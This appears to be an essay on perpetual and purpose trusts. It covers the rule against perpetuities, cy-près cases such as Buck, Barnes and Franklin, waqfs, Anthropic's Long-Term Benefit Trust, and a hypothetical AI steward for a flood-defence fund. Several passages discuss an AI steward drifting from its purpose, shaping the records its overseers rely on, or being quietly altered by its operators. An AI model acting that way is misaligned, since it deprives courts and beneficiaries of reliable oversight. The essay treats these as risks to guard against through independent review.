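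On average, abolishing the rule raised a state's reported trust assets by about $6 billion, or 20 per cent, and its average account size by about $200,000. Seventeen states abolished the rule during the period, which implies that roughly $100 billion moved, a tenth of the trust money reported in 2003. That total is a rough estimate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of $11 billion to $200 billion. States that taxed the income of out-of-state trusts had no observable gain.

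The reports did not show how much of this money was in perpetual trusts. In Illinois the average account grew from $1.4 million to nearly $2.5 million within two years of abolition, well above the tax exemption at the time. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach suspect that families who opened an exempt trust moved the rest of their trust business to the same bank. The data also omit single-family trust companies, which do not report to federal regulators.

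In *Perpetuities or Taxes?* (2006), Schanzenbach and Sitkoff found that abolishing the rule had not increased a state's trust business before the 1986 tax, and concluded that the tax had caused the rise of perpetual trusts. *How Important Are Perpetual Tax Savings?* disagrees about how much tax matters, calculating that the tax benefits are quite modest and inferring from tax returns that perpetual trusts probably account for little of the trust business in states that allow them. Both findings could hold if abolition works partly as advertising, attracting clients who then buy ordinary trusts instead.

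The competition has continued since 2003. Kraning's *Trust the Process* describes South Dakota as the centre of the industry, attracting billionaires and wealthy foreigners with its tax rules as well as its trust law. A state that kept a strict limit would lose business without stopping its residents from creating long trusts elsewhere. Founders who want a time limit therefore have to write it into the deed and make sure nobody can escape it by moving the trust.

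### Tax, concentrated wealth and family

Waggoner objects that Congress never meant to exempt a trust from tax for centuries, and that a tax loophole should not determine how long the dead may control property. One answer is to repair the tax law and leave trust law alone. The US Treasury proposed ending the exemption after 90 years, but Congress did not adopt the idea. That reform would address the lost revenue but would still let a founder control a fortune for ever, though the fortune would be taxed.

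A second worry is that long trusts make property idle. The old rule ensured that somebody would eventually own land outright and could sell it, but modern trustees can usually sell what they hold and reinvest the money, so this worry has lost much of its force. Concentration of wealth is harder to dismiss. Sitkoff replies that a trust could amass a disproportionate fortune only by outperforming all other investments, and the Thellusson and Franklin funds came nowhere near doing so. But a trust that never spends can grow faster than the wealth of people who earn the same return and live on part of it. High costs and poor investments held those old funds back. An AI steward that charged little and invested well could avoid both problems, so their history is weak evidence that the coastal fund would not grow disproportionately large.

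Supporters of dynasty trusts also want to protect families from creditors, divorces and spendthrift heirs. A trust under the old rule already did this for about a century, and Waggoner doubts that "family" means much after that. He assumes two children per couple, 25 years between generations and a lifespan of 75 years:

| Years after the trust begins | Living beneficiaries |
|---|---|
| 150 | About 450 |
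| 250 | More than 7,000 |
| 350 | About 114,500 |

Descendants born 300 years after the founder's death would be about as closely related to him as to a random stranger. On Waggoner's assumptions, the number of descendants doubles every 25 years, so the trust would have to grow by 2.8 per cent a year, after costs and payments, to keep each person's share the same. The number of descendants would be lower if distant cousins had children together and higher if people lived longer.

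In 2010 the American Law Institute, an influential body of judges, lawyers and professors, called the movement towards perpetual trusts "ill advised". It proposed that a trust should end by the death of the last beneficiary who is no more than two generations younger than the founder. Ireland's Law Reform Commission recommended abolishing the rule against perpetuities, reasoning that a court's power to vary a trust can deal with the few troublesome cases more precisely than a time limit.

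Defenders of perpetual trusts also point out that the debate has concentrated on rich families and overlooked long trusts that serve the public. The coastal fund is one of these. It does not support a growing number of descendants who are strangers to the founder, and a city's need for flood defences does not fade with each generation. But it shares some other problems with dynasty trusts. Waggoner notes that a trust company chosen today is unlikely to survive in its present form for 200 years, and that nobody drafting a deed in 1650 could have provided for adopted children or surrogate births. Someone drafting a deed in 2026 may be equally wrong about how cities will cope with the sea.

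### A clock for a steward that does not die

The common-law period is measured by human lives. In 1932 an Irish judge, dealing with a gift for the care of greyhounds, confirmed that animals' lives do not count. An AI has no lifespan that could replace a human life as the measure. One model might be out of use within five years, but a trust company could keep replacing it with newer ones for centuries. The founder could use the lives of a group of babies to measure the period, but the fund would then probably end in the first half of the 22nd century, on a date unrelated to the city.

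Human deaths also force people to review a trust. A new trustee has to read the files, and heirs who finally receive the property decide for themselves what to do with it. An AI steward might never create such an occasion, since its developer could update it without anyone outside asking whether it should continue. The deed has to create the occasion, and the founder could choose among three arrangements:

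| | 125-year term | Renewal every 25 years | No term |
|---|---|---|---|
| People it could serve | Those born from 2101 to 2151 | Later generations, if renewals continue | Later generations, while the money lasts |
| What prompts a review | The approaching end | Each renewal | Nothing, unless the deed adds it |
| Main danger | Protection stops while the sea still rises | Living people refuse renewal to get the money | A bad steward stays for centuries |

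A fixed term is the simplest to enforce because nobody has to judge whether the fund is doing well. It also limits the fund's growth. At 3 per cent a year with no grants, $100 million would reach about $4 billion by 2151, compared with $37 billion after 200 years. But as the end approached, the AI would have reason to spend the remaining money on mediocre projects. If the residents were to receive whatever was left, they would press the AI to spend nothing.

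Renewal gives people a regular chance to correct mistakes, but the first three decisions would fall in 2051, 2076 and 2101, before any beneficiary could speak. If refusing to renew released the money, the people deciding, or their neighbours, could gain by ending the fund.

Under Jersey law, the founder could avoid this by giving the trust no fixed term and making only the AI's authority renewable. That authority might lapse every ten years unless a court renewed it after hearing from the enforcer and an independent advocate for people born after 2100. If the court refused, the trust company would hold the money in simple investments and pay for essential repairs until the court approved another steward. Nobody would receive the fund's money because of the refusal. Because the AI would have written most of the records the court would see, engineers with no ties to its developer should test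 the AI before the court decides.

The deed should also cap the fund's savings, perhaps at several times the estimated cost of protecting the city for the next century, and specify where any surplus goes. Finally, it should define an event that ends the trust, such as the city's permanent evacuation.

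## When a purpose goes out of date

A long-running fund can fail its founder in two opposite ways. The first is purpose drift, in which a steward's conduct gradually departs from its purpose. The coastal fund would drift if its AI paid for a promenade in 2050 because residents wanted one, then for a marina, and by 2080 treated the money as a budget for improving the seafront. Researchers have begun to measure drift in AI agents, but trusts have a much longer record of it. The second is rigidity, in which a steward keeps following a purpose that has stopped making sense. The AI would be rigid if it kept raising a sea wall around streets that everyone had left.

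People often disagree about which failure has occurred. If the AI abandoned the wall and paid for homes inland, someone who thought the fund existed to protect a place would call that drift, while someone who thought it existed to protect the city's people would call it common sense. Any legal remedy for an outdated purpose therefore has to settle what the purpose was and who has the authority to decide that.

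### Four ways to change a trust

Cy-près (from the Norman French for "as near as possible") is a court's power to redirect a charitable gift to a similar purpose when the original one has failed. *The Buck Trust* (Dale, 1987) sets out the usual American test. The original purpose must be, or have become, impossible, impracticable or illegal, and the founder must have had a wider charitable intention that a new purpose could serve. A gift to a hospital that has closed would normally pass, since the founder probably wanted to help the sick. Legislators have loosened the test in places. England widened its version in 1960, and the Uniform Trust Code lets a court act when a purpose has become "wasteful".

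Deviation lets a court change how a trust pursues its purpose, but not the purpose itself. Goldman's *Just What the Doctor Ordered?* compares two versions of the test from the Restatements, the American Law Institute's influential summaries of the law. Under the older version, circumstances that the founder did not anticipate must threaten to "defeat or substantially impair" the trust's purposes. Under the 2003 version, it is enough that a change would further those purposes. A court applying the older rule can let trustees sell a charity's land and rebuild elsewhere, even if the founder forbade it, unless keeping the charity on that land was an essential part of what the founder wanted.

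Decanting does not require a judge's approval. A trustee who has the power to pay capital to a beneficiary instead pays it into a new trust for that beneficiary, with different terms. Most American states now have statutes that permit this, within limits. Whether a decanting is valid depends mainly on whether the trustee's discretion over the capital was wide enough and was used for a proper purpose.

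Finally, the founder can write a power of amendment into the deed and give it to a protector, a committee or the trustee. The power's limits depend on its wording, and courts presume that nobody may use a general power to replace the trust's purpose.

| Remedy | What it changes | Who decides | Open to a non-charitable purpose trust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cy-près | The purpose | Court | Traditionally no; Jersey and Cayman statutes provide an equivalent |
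| Deviation | The means | Court | Generally yes |
| Decanting | The terms, by moving the property | Trustee | Rarely |
| Amendment power | Whatever the deed allows | Whoever the deed names | Yes, if the founder included one |

Decanting is of little use to a purpose trust because there is usually no beneficiary to whom the trustee could pay the capital. The traditional limit on cy-près is a more serious problem because, when a private purpose failed, the property generally went back to the founder or the founder's heirs, who might by then number in the thousands. Jersey's trust statute avoids this by letting the Royal Court substitute another purpose consistent with the founder's original intention. Cayman law requires the trustee of a STAR trust to apply to the court if changed circumstances have made the purpose obsolete, unless the deed provides its own method of reform.

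### The Buck Trust

Beryl Buck, a childless widow who lived in Marin County, north of San Francisco, died in 1975. She left most of her estate for the needy of Marin and for other charitable, religious or educational purposes there. The tax authorities valued her main asset, shares in a small oil company, at about $11.7 million. In 1979 Shell bought the company, and the shares brought in $253 million. By 1987, according to Dale, the trust held about $450 million for a county of 227,000 people that was the second richest in the United States.

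Buck had chosen the San Francisco Foundation to distribute the money. It was a community foundation, a charity that manages many donors' gifts for one region, and it served Marin and four other counties. In *The Unique Challenge of the Buck Trust*, the foundation recalls having to give Marin far more each year than the other four counties combined, while organisations outside Marin pressed it to share the money.

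The foundation's rules already gave it a power of amendment, which allowed it to vary the purpose of a gift without going to court, but only by a unanimous vote. In January 1984 its committee split four to two, with one abstention. The majority asked the court for cy-près instead. They wanted to spend an unspecified part of the income in the other four counties after a three-year transition.

Their case was weak under the usual test. They argued that spending the money in Marin was inefficient, given the size of the fund and the greater poverty nearby, but not that it was impossible or illegal, or that Marin had run out of needs. A year earlier, the foundation's own director had written that worthwhile applications from Marin exceeded the income and would probably do so for at least five more years.

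At trial, the judge excluded evidence about needs in other counties, so the foundation tried to show that its grants in Marin had been inefficient, and its staff had to criticise projects they had previously praised. The recipients were furious. Marin County, the state's Attorney General and Buck's other trustees all opposed the change. After nearly six months the foundation withdrew its petition and resigned as trustee. A group of 46 objectors kept pursuing the claim, so the judge still had to decide it, and in August 1986 he ruled that cy-près did not apply. The trust paid the lawyers' fees of more than $12 million.

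John Simon, a Yale professor, had argued that Buck never meant to make such a lopsided gift. In his view, her fortune had produced a "posthumous surprise", and she might have wanted to share it with Marin's neighbours. The judge found that she wanted the money spent in Marin whatever it was worth. He had good evidence, since each of her five wills since 1961 had contained the same restriction. Her lawyer and friend John Cook agreed, though he was also one of the trustees opposing the change. Murphy suggests that an AI trained on Buck's papers could have answered the question, but her wills did not address a fortune of $450 million, and her papers might not have either.

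The ruling was faithful to Buck. A purpose has not gone out of date just because the money could do more good elsewhere, and a steward that could redirect funds on that ground would soon have no fixed purpose. The will also left more room than the foundation's petition suggested. As Dale points out, it restricted where the money was spent but not who could benefit, so a research centre in Marin could serve everyone. In 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Charity Groups Vying for Buck's $438-Million Fund*, the same judge considered 21 proposals for major projects and meant to favour those that would most benefit "all humankind". By then a new trustee, the Marin Community Foundation, had taken over, and its *Our History* dates its opening to January 1987.

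### Pulitzer and *The World*

The newspaper owner Joseph Pulitzer died in 1911 and left his shares in two publishing companies in trust for his family. His trustees could sell the shares in the St Louis company, but they could not sell those in the company that published *The World*, his New York paper, "under any circumstances whatever". He told his sons and descendants to preserve and perpetuate the paper as a public institution, "from motives higher than mere gain".

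By 1931 the company's three New York papers were losing readers and advertisers. They had lost nearly $2 million in 1930, despite large spending cuts, and the company expected to lose $2.5 million in 1931. Its reserves would last three months at most. Pulitzer's three sons, who were the trustees and also received income from the trust, had a contract to sell the papers and asked the court for permission. Fourteen of the fifteen people who would eventually inherit the capital were children, so the court appointed two guardians to represent them.

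Judge James Foley allowed a sale in *In re the Estate of Pulitzer*. He explained that a court can protect beneficiaries from losing a trust's main asset even when the founder has expressly forbidden its sale. He reasoned that Pulitzer's "dominant purpose" must have been to provide an income for his children and capital for his grandchildren, and that a man of such business sense could not have wanted the newspapers to continue out of "mere vanity" until they had used up everything.

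The decision made financial sense. The papers were failing whatever the court did, and a ban on selling would probably have cost the family the value of its shares without saving *The World*. But Foley reached it by treating the paper's survival as secondary to a return for Pulitzer's family, although Pulitzer had described the paper as a public institution for which he had sacrificed his health. The beneficiaries were relatives who wanted income, so nobody with a right to be heard had much reason to argue that the paper's survival should come first.

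Foley also held that he had no power to approve the contract or choose between buyers. One rival offer came from a group of veteran employees, who might have kept the papers going. He left the choice to the company's directors, who included Pulitzer's sons. In a separate ruling, *In re the Estate of Pulitzer*, the New York Surrogate's Court held that editors and managers had no legal interest in the estate, although Pulitzer had let the trustees sell them some of the shares when the trust ended. In a third ruling, also titled *In re the Estate of Pulitzer* (1934), the court concluded that economic necessity had destroyed Pulitzer's programme, along with his restrictions on how his heirs managed the papers.

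A founder who cares more about a purpose than about any beneficiary could therefore have the deed require the trustee to look for the solution closest to the purpose before looking for the highest price. Otherwise, a trustee who starts by saving the assets may never consider whether any of the purpose could be saved too.

### The Barnes Foundation

Albert Barnes made a fortune from an antiseptic and spent much of it on paintings by Cézanne, Matisse, Soutine and others. In 1922 he established a foundation to teach art, in a gallery beside an arboretum in Lower Merion, a suburb of Philadelphia. The indenture that set the foundation's terms closed the collection at his death and required the paintings to stay "in exactly the places" where he and his wife left them. Barnes quarrelled with Philadelphia's elite all his life and rarely let strangers into the gallery.

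He died in 1951. By 2002 his limits on investment and decades of litigation had drained the endowment. Three charitable foundations led a rescue worth more than $150 million, on condition that the gallery move to central Philadelphia and the board grow from five trustees to fifteen. The trustees asked the court to approve both changes, relying mainly on the doctrine of deviation.

Judge Stanley Ott approved the larger board in January 2004, but he wanted proof that the move was necessary, so he told the trustees to find out whether they could raise $50 million by selling property that Barnes had not hung in the gallery. After six days of hearings, he ruled in December that the move was the least drastic change that would preserve the organisation. The trustees would recreate the old gallery inside a larger building and keep the paintings arranged as they were.

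Supporters of the move argued, reasonably, that a bankrupt foundation could teach nobody and that the arrangement of the paintings mattered more to Barnes's teaching method than their location. Barnes had also provided that if his plan became impossible, the collection should go to an institution "in Philadelphia, Pennsylvania, or its suburbs". Goldman admits to wanting the gallery near his own flat, but he thinks that Pennsylvania's courts applied the looser test of 2003 while claiming to follow the stricter one.

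Two features of the case should worry anyone designing a steward. First, the trustees described Barnes's purpose so generally, as the advancement of education and the appreciation of fine art, that almost every specific instruction he gave becomes an administrative detail that a court can change. Second, the donors created much of the necessity for the move by making it a condition of their money. Goldman argues that if they had offered the same money without that condition, the court would almost certainly have refused to allow the move. Outsiders with enough money could therefore buy a change that the trustees could not have obtained on their own.

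The court heard little opposition. Only the Attorney General had the authority to demand information about alternatives, but he supported the petition before the hearings began. Ott complained that the Attorney General's office had acted as "second chair" to the foundation's lawyers. Ott let some students oppose the move, but only as advisers to the court without full standing. Goldman sees a general bias in such cases, because trustees claim to speak for the dead founder and few other people have the right to contradict them.

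Later challenges failed. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Court throws out suit to stop Barnes move* (2008) reported Ott's ruling that neither a citizens' group nor the county had standing to reopen the case. He again refused to reopen it three years later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Barnes Foundation's disputed relocation is upheld by judge* (2011), and the new gallery opened in 2012.

In July 2023 the court allowed the foundation to lend some works and temporarily move others within the building, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *What you need to know about changes to the Barnes Foundation* (2023). ARCS's *The Barnes Foundation can lend its artwork, court rules* adds that the foundation seems to have sought these changes quietly and that no opponent appears to have been granted standing.

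The move alone could count as fidelity under pressure, but the whole sequence looks more like drift. In the 1990s, when the foundation still insisted that it would never move to Philadelphia, a court let the collection tour during a renovation. The later move preserved the arrangement of the paintings, which was the best argument that it respected Barnes's wishes. Eleven years after the move, the foundation won the right to alter that arrangement for exhibitions. Each request took the result of the last one as its starting point. A court reviewing an AI steward should compare every proposal with the original deed as well as with current practice.

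### Franklin's two cities

Benjamin Franklin's 200-year trusts for Boston and Philadelphia allow an unusually direct comparison because they started with the same terms and sum but had different managers. Elected selectmen and the ministers of the town's oldest churches managed Boston's fund, while the city corporation managed Philadelphia's.

Franklin had started in business with loans from two friends and wanted to help other young craftsmen in the same way. Under his instructions, which Vierling (1923) quotes in *The Franklin Trust*, the managers were to lend between £15 and £60 at 5 per cent interest to married men under 25 who had completed an apprenticeship. Each borrower needed two respectable citizens to guarantee the loan and had to repay a tenth of it every year. The managers would lend the repayments to new borrowers. The public works due after the first century would take about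 three-quarters of the fund.

The lending became outdated long before the fund ran out of money. The Boston managers lent nearly everything at first, but qualified applicants became scarce as apprenticeship declined and guarantors grew harder to find. Guarantors had reason to hesitate, because they had repaid at least 50 of the 91 loans made from 1811 onwards, in whole or in part, according to a record quoted in *Philadelphia and Boston During the Early Times*. By 1836 less than 6 per cent of the fund was on loan, according to Wilkins (1960), in *Franklin Foundation v. Attorney General*, and the managers made their last loan in about 1886. They kept most of the money with a life insurance company instead.

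Philadelphia's fund suffered more from its managers. Schwartz (2009) reports in *Ben Franklin's Gift that Keeps on Giving* that officials there diverted large sums to cover public debt, although Boston's officials also used money for favoured building projects. According to the Board of Directors of City Trusts' *About Us*, prominent Philadelphians were so dissatisfied with how the city's councils ran such funds that they pressed for a separate board.

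The table compares the results without adjusting for inflation. The growth rates are calculated from the balances that *Franklin Foundation v. Attorney General* (Wilkins, Schwartz and Greaney, 1993) reports. Philadelphia's rate for the second century assumes that the city kept back about a quarter of its fund, as Franklin directed.

| | Boston | Philadelphia | Franklin's forecast for each |
|---|---|---|---|
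| Fund after about 100 years | $391,000 | $100,000 | $582,000 |
| Yearly growth, first century | 4.6% | 3.2% | 5% |
| Fund after about 200 years | $4.65 million | $2 million | $18 million |
| Yearly growth, second century | 4.0% | 4.5% | 5% |

During the first century, Boston's fund grew 1.4 percentage points a year faster than Philadelphia's and ended up almost four times as large. In the second century, Philadelphia's remaining money appears to have grown faster. BenefitsPRO's *The Tale of Two Trusts* (2017) blames politicians for Boston's weaker performance after the Second World War. Boston's faster growth did not last the full 200 years, so a founder cannot secure a fund for two centuries by picking the better manager at the start.

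The comparison is not a true experiment, because Franklin did not assign the managers at random and the cities had different economies and courts. With only two funds, luck could explain much of the gap. But Yenawine concludes in *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue* (1995) that the managers in both cities failed to keep lending to individuals, which was the part of the plan meant to teach industry and independence. The money grew in both cities even though the lending that was supposed to make it grow did not last.

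Boston's courts resisted several attempts to take the money early. The most instructive followed a 1958 statute that would release the money if the state's highest court agreed. In 1959 the managers asked the court to end the trust 32 years early because they could no longer find borrowers who met Franklin's terms. They wanted the money for a technical school they also ran, which the first century's payout had built. The court agreed that the lending plan might be useless, but found that Franklin had a second purpose, to give money to later generations in Boston and Massachusetts. That purpose could still succeed, so the trust continued. Chief Justice Wilkins wrote that "the courts alone" could decide whether a trust had achieved its purposes.

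Legislators tried again in 1977, with a bill to give the money to Boston University. The court advised that this would be an unconstitutional use of cy-près by the legislature. The trust ended on schedule in 1991, and two years later the court, in a judgment by Greaney, rejected the school's claim that the 1958 statute had already awarded it the money. The city and state were free to choose how to use the money, and Schwartz reports that the school eventually received the Boston fund.

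Courts protected Franklin's money well but did less for his borrowers. For most of the 20th century, Boston's fund didn't make the loans he had specified and offered young workers no equivalent, and no one had a strong reason to demand one. Swett's *Guide to the Franklin Fund records* explains that the managers handed over the first century's payout in 1894, but the school didn't open until 1908, partly because of a dispute about who the lawful managers were.

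Both funds can be traced from beginning to end, so the comparison does not leave out a failure. But people study them because Franklin was famous, and his fame probably helped protect them. By the 1860s Philadelphia held more than two dozen other charitable funds, some much older or larger. A history of all of them would be better evidence of what usually happens to such funds.

### Rigidity across an economy

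The waqf, an Islamic endowment, offers evidence on a much larger scale. A founder permanently gave up property, usually land or buildings, and dedicated the income to a stated use such as a school, a fountain or a soup kitchen. A caretaker managed the endowment under a judge's supervision. For centuries, waqfs supplied many of the public services in Middle Eastern cities.

The economist Timur Kuran, in *The Provision of Public Goods under Islamic Law* (2001), argues that this system helped to hold the region's economy back. His account runs in four steps:

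1. Rulers could seize private fortunes but hesitated to touch property with a religious status. Wealthy people therefore put property into waqfs, and could name themselves or their relatives as paid caretakers.
2. The deed fixed how the caretaker must use the income, in principle for ever. A waqf was not a corporation, so it could not easily rewrite its own rules or merge with others.
3. As technology, trade and cities changed, a large share of the region's wealth stayed committed to old uses.
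4. Caretakers and tenants who wanted changes had to find a way around the deed, often with the help of a judge who expected payment. The changes that got through tended to suit those people more than the public.

On this account, rigidity leads to capture, meaning control of an institution by people who use it for themselves. Strict terms led people to make changes through private bargains, where nobody had to justify them. The same could happen to an AI steward if no legitimate process could revise its purpose. Its operators might change its behaviour through updates or carefully worded instructions, and describe each change as maintenance.

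Other historians think Kuran overstates how rigid waqfs were. Murat Çizakça has studied Ottoman cash waqfs, which held money and lent it out, and so could move capital between borrowers. Judges also allowed caretakers to exchange unproductive property or let it on very long leases. Kuran accepts that these devices existed but regards them as limited and costly. The argument about economic decline is harder to prove, because wars, taxation and weak governments affected the same places at the same time. Europe also had perpetual charities with fixed purposes. Kuran answers that Europe had self-governing corporations as well, which could change their own rules.

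The surviving records can make waqfs look better or worse than they were. A waqf that lasted for 300 years left far more records than one that lost its only building in a fire, so the archives make endowments look durable. Court registers mostly record disputes and requests for change, which can make ordinary caretakers look more troublesome than they were. Kuran's mechanism is persuasive as a warning about what strict terms can do, but it is weaker evidence of how often they did it.

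### Companies owned by foundations

Danish companies suggest that a business with a fixed owner can still adapt. In Denmark, a foundation with no owners of its own often controls a business under a charter written by the founder. The brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk are both controlled this way. The charter usually requires the foundation to look after the company and give surplus money to research or charity, but allows the business to change its products.

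*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen et al., 2018) compared foundation-owned companies with Danish firms under other kinds of ownership. The foundation-owned companies survived longer, borrowed less and replaced their managers less often. Supporters of foundation ownership commonly say that about 60 per cent of these companies survive for 40 years, compared with about 10 per cent of other firms.

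A gap that large probably reflects more than ownership. Founders usually transfer a company to a foundation after years of success, so many of these companies had already survived the period in which most new firms fail. This is survivorship bias, the error of judging a method only by the cases that survived. A fairer comparison would match each company with others of the same age, size and profitability on the day the foundation took over, then follow every company, including those the foundation later sold.

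Survival is also weak evidence of fidelity to a founder's purpose. A company can last for a century by abandoning everything its founder cared about, and a foundation that closed after completing its task would count as a failure in these figures. The Danish evidence does support the modest point that a charter gives managers less reason to break its terms when markets change if it fixes the owner's duties and leaves the methods open.

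### When the coastal city moves inland

Suppose the government rebuilds the coastal city 20 kilometres inland after two severe floods. By 2130, all but 4,000 of its 200,000 residents have moved, and the coastal fund still holds $600 million. The deed ends the trust if the city is permanently evacuated, but those 4,000 people remain, and the new city has the old one's name, council and schools. The AI could keep paying for the old sea wall, treat the new city as the one it serves, or report that its purpose has failed.

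The AI will probably have the best information about the move, and should have a duty to report early signs that the purpose is failing. But it should not declare alone that the purpose has failed. In earlier cases, those who asked for changes usually stood to gain from them. The San Francisco Foundation wanted to spend Buck's money across its whole region, the Barnes trustees needed the donors' money, and Franklin's managers wanted funds for their own school. An AI may have no such interest, but its developer would keep earning fees if the fund were given a new purpose.

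An AI could also help cause the failure it reports. If it had cut spending on the wall in 2100, that decision might be why the city became unsafe thirty years later. If its understanding of the purpose had already drifted, it would use that drifted understanding to judge whether the purpose still made sense, so a check inside the same system would be unlikely to catch the error.

The trust company has a similar interest in keeping its fees, and residents who want the money should not decide either. The Royal Court should have the final say, under a procedure that the founder writes into the deed:

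1. The deed sets measurable triggers, such as the loss of 80 per cent of the city's homes or five years without public services. A trigger starts a review and does not end the trust.
2. The enforcer, the Attorney General, the advocate for people not yet born or the AI can also call for a review. The trust company must then apply to the court.
3. Large grants stop during the review, but the fund keeps paying for repairs and evacuation that protect the people who remain.
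4. Independent engineers examine the AI's data and its past decisions, including any that made the move more likely.
5. The fund pays a lawyer to argue that the original purpose can still work, so that the court does not hear only one side, as it largely did in the Barnes case. A limit on total legal costs guards against another bill like Buck's.

The founder should also rank the purposes that could replace the original one. Protecting the same community in its new location might come first, followed by protecting other low-lying cities. The people who ask for the change should not receive the money. In this example, the court could reserve enough to protect or relocate the last 4,000 residents, then let the fund serve the inland city if that city faced a comparable danger from water. If the inland city were safe, the money should go to the next purpose on the list, even though the city's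 residents would be the descendants of the people the founder had in mind.

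## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a purpose trust over an AI company

The most prominent purpose trust built around AI is the Long-Term Benefit Trust at Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude models. Its trustees are humans who oversee an AI developer, so it is not an AI steward. Their main power is to choose directors for the company's board, and they do not manage investments or make grants. But the trust's designers faced much the same problem as the founder of the coastal fund. They wanted people to stay loyal to a purpose whose intended beneficiary, humanity as a whole, cannot instruct them or complain.

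### A stockholder that cannot profit

Anthropic explained in 2023 why it created the trust. Only stockholders can elect, remove and sue a company's directors, so directors have reason to put stockholders' financial interests first. Customers and suppliers can negotiate contracts that protect them, but bystanders have no contract with the company. Anthropic expected AI to affect bystanders on an unusually large scale, for example by disrupting the economy or threatening national security. It doubted that the usual corporate rules would serve them.

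Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation, a type of Delaware company whose directors balance stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of other people the company affects. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Its directors may therefore give up some profit for the public's benefit, but the public has no power to remove them if they never do so.

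Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who all advised Anthropic on the trust's design, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* as a Delaware purpose trust that holds stock in the company and has five voting trustees. The trust's purpose mirrors the company's, so the trustees have to consider profit as well as safety. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive.

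The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, and the trustees have no financial stake in the company. In 2023 the stock let the trustees elect one of five directors, and they were due to elect a majority within four years. Anthropic meant the trust to influence rare decisions by the company's leaders, such as whether to test a future model carefully for catastrophic risks or rush to release it before competitors release theirs. It did not expect the trustees to interfere in everyday business.

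Trustees can influence such decisions only if they hear about them in time. Morley and colleagues describe an agreement that lets trustees ask for any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company can withhold some of it, for instance to protect customers' confidential data or to avoid a clearly unreasonable expense. It must also warn the trust before taking certain actions. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous loops (2026), these include transferring a sufficiently capable model. The trustees' rights are wider than those Jersey gives an enforcer by default, but the trustees still depend mainly on the company they oversee for information. Outside evaluators working inside the company could give them another source.

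### Control after the stock market listing

The company's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Critics quoted in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (McQue, 2026) expect the listing to test its commitment to safety. Before the listing, the company asked stockholders to approve a special class of shares that would give its co-founders control of most votes, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The table combines details from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, and *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

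| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of directors the trust does not choose | None |
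| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | None |

The trust's majority is less secure than the table suggests. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) describes a board of seven. The trust elects three directors, and the other stockholders elect three, with the founders holding most of the votes. The trust also nominates the seventh, but it can appoint or remove that director only with the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

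Suppose the trustees want to delay a new model and the founders want to release it. The trustees could replace their own three directors with people who favour delay, while the founders' three directors vote for release. The seventh director would then cast the deciding vote, and the trustees could not replace that director without the committee's consent. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley whom Ortutay interviewed, similarly warns that the trust may be unable to remove a majority of the board.

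The trust seems to have had more power on paper before the listing. At that time, it elected four of the seven directors, according to loops, who mentions no need for a committee's consent. But one of those seats had been vacant since May, and if the trust's three remaining directors had opposed the other three, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would normally have broken the tie. The trust therefore lacked a working majority for more than four months.

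The founders' control protects the company from investors who care only about profit. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their Anthropic shares, and Class F lets them keep their collective votes when they do. But the founders' control also strengthens the people who run the company against the trust, which has to restrain them if their judgement fails.

### What happens when the founders have gone

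The Class F share disappears after 90 days in which fewer than three of the seven co-founders belong to the company that holds it. Until then, if no majority of them agrees on how to vote, the share's votes divide in the same proportions as those of the Class A shares. Class T has no expiry date. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust will run the company once enough founders leave.

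According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will by then have divided into three groups of directors serving three-year terms. Only about a third of the seats would come up for election each year, which would slow down both a hostile buyer and stockholders with a good reason to replace the board. Under the plan, directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public purpose even if Class T stock disappeared or passed to someone not bound by the mission.

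Those provisions alone would be a weak safeguard. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, explain that when directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation balance its duties, their decision will stand if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and chose something that a person of sound judgement could approve. Fried and Reiter worry that directors can use this freedom to neglect profit, but directors who favoured profit almost every time could probably pass the same test.

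The trustees would therefore matter most after the people who could explain the trust's purpose had left, but the trustees have changed quickly too. Of the five whom Anthropic named in 2023, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, was still among the four serving in October 2026. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court whose appointment Anthropic (2026) announced that January, was not among them. Anthropic had named at least nine people to the five seats in about three years. One-year terms make it easy to drop a trustee who does nothing, but also one who asks awkward questions. Trustees who leave so soon may also have little time to learn how the company works.

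### Who can enforce, change or end the trust

According to Morley and colleagues, the trust agreement gives the right to enforce the trust to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. The holding period should deter people from buying shares just to sue. The right to enforce the trust does not let anyone give the trustees orders.

These parties are unlikely to defend the public, though. The company and its investors have a reason to sue if the trustees obstruct a profitable product, but may be quite content if the trustees approve everything. Morley and colleagues mention no right for members of the public to enforce the trust. The coastal fund's independent enforcer, by contrast, would have a duty to act when the trustee was too compliant.

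Morley and colleagues list three ways to make major changes to the trust:

- the trustees and the stockholders agree
- the trustees and the company's directors agree, but only until the trust gains the power to elect a majority of the board
- a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders agrees, even if the trustees object.

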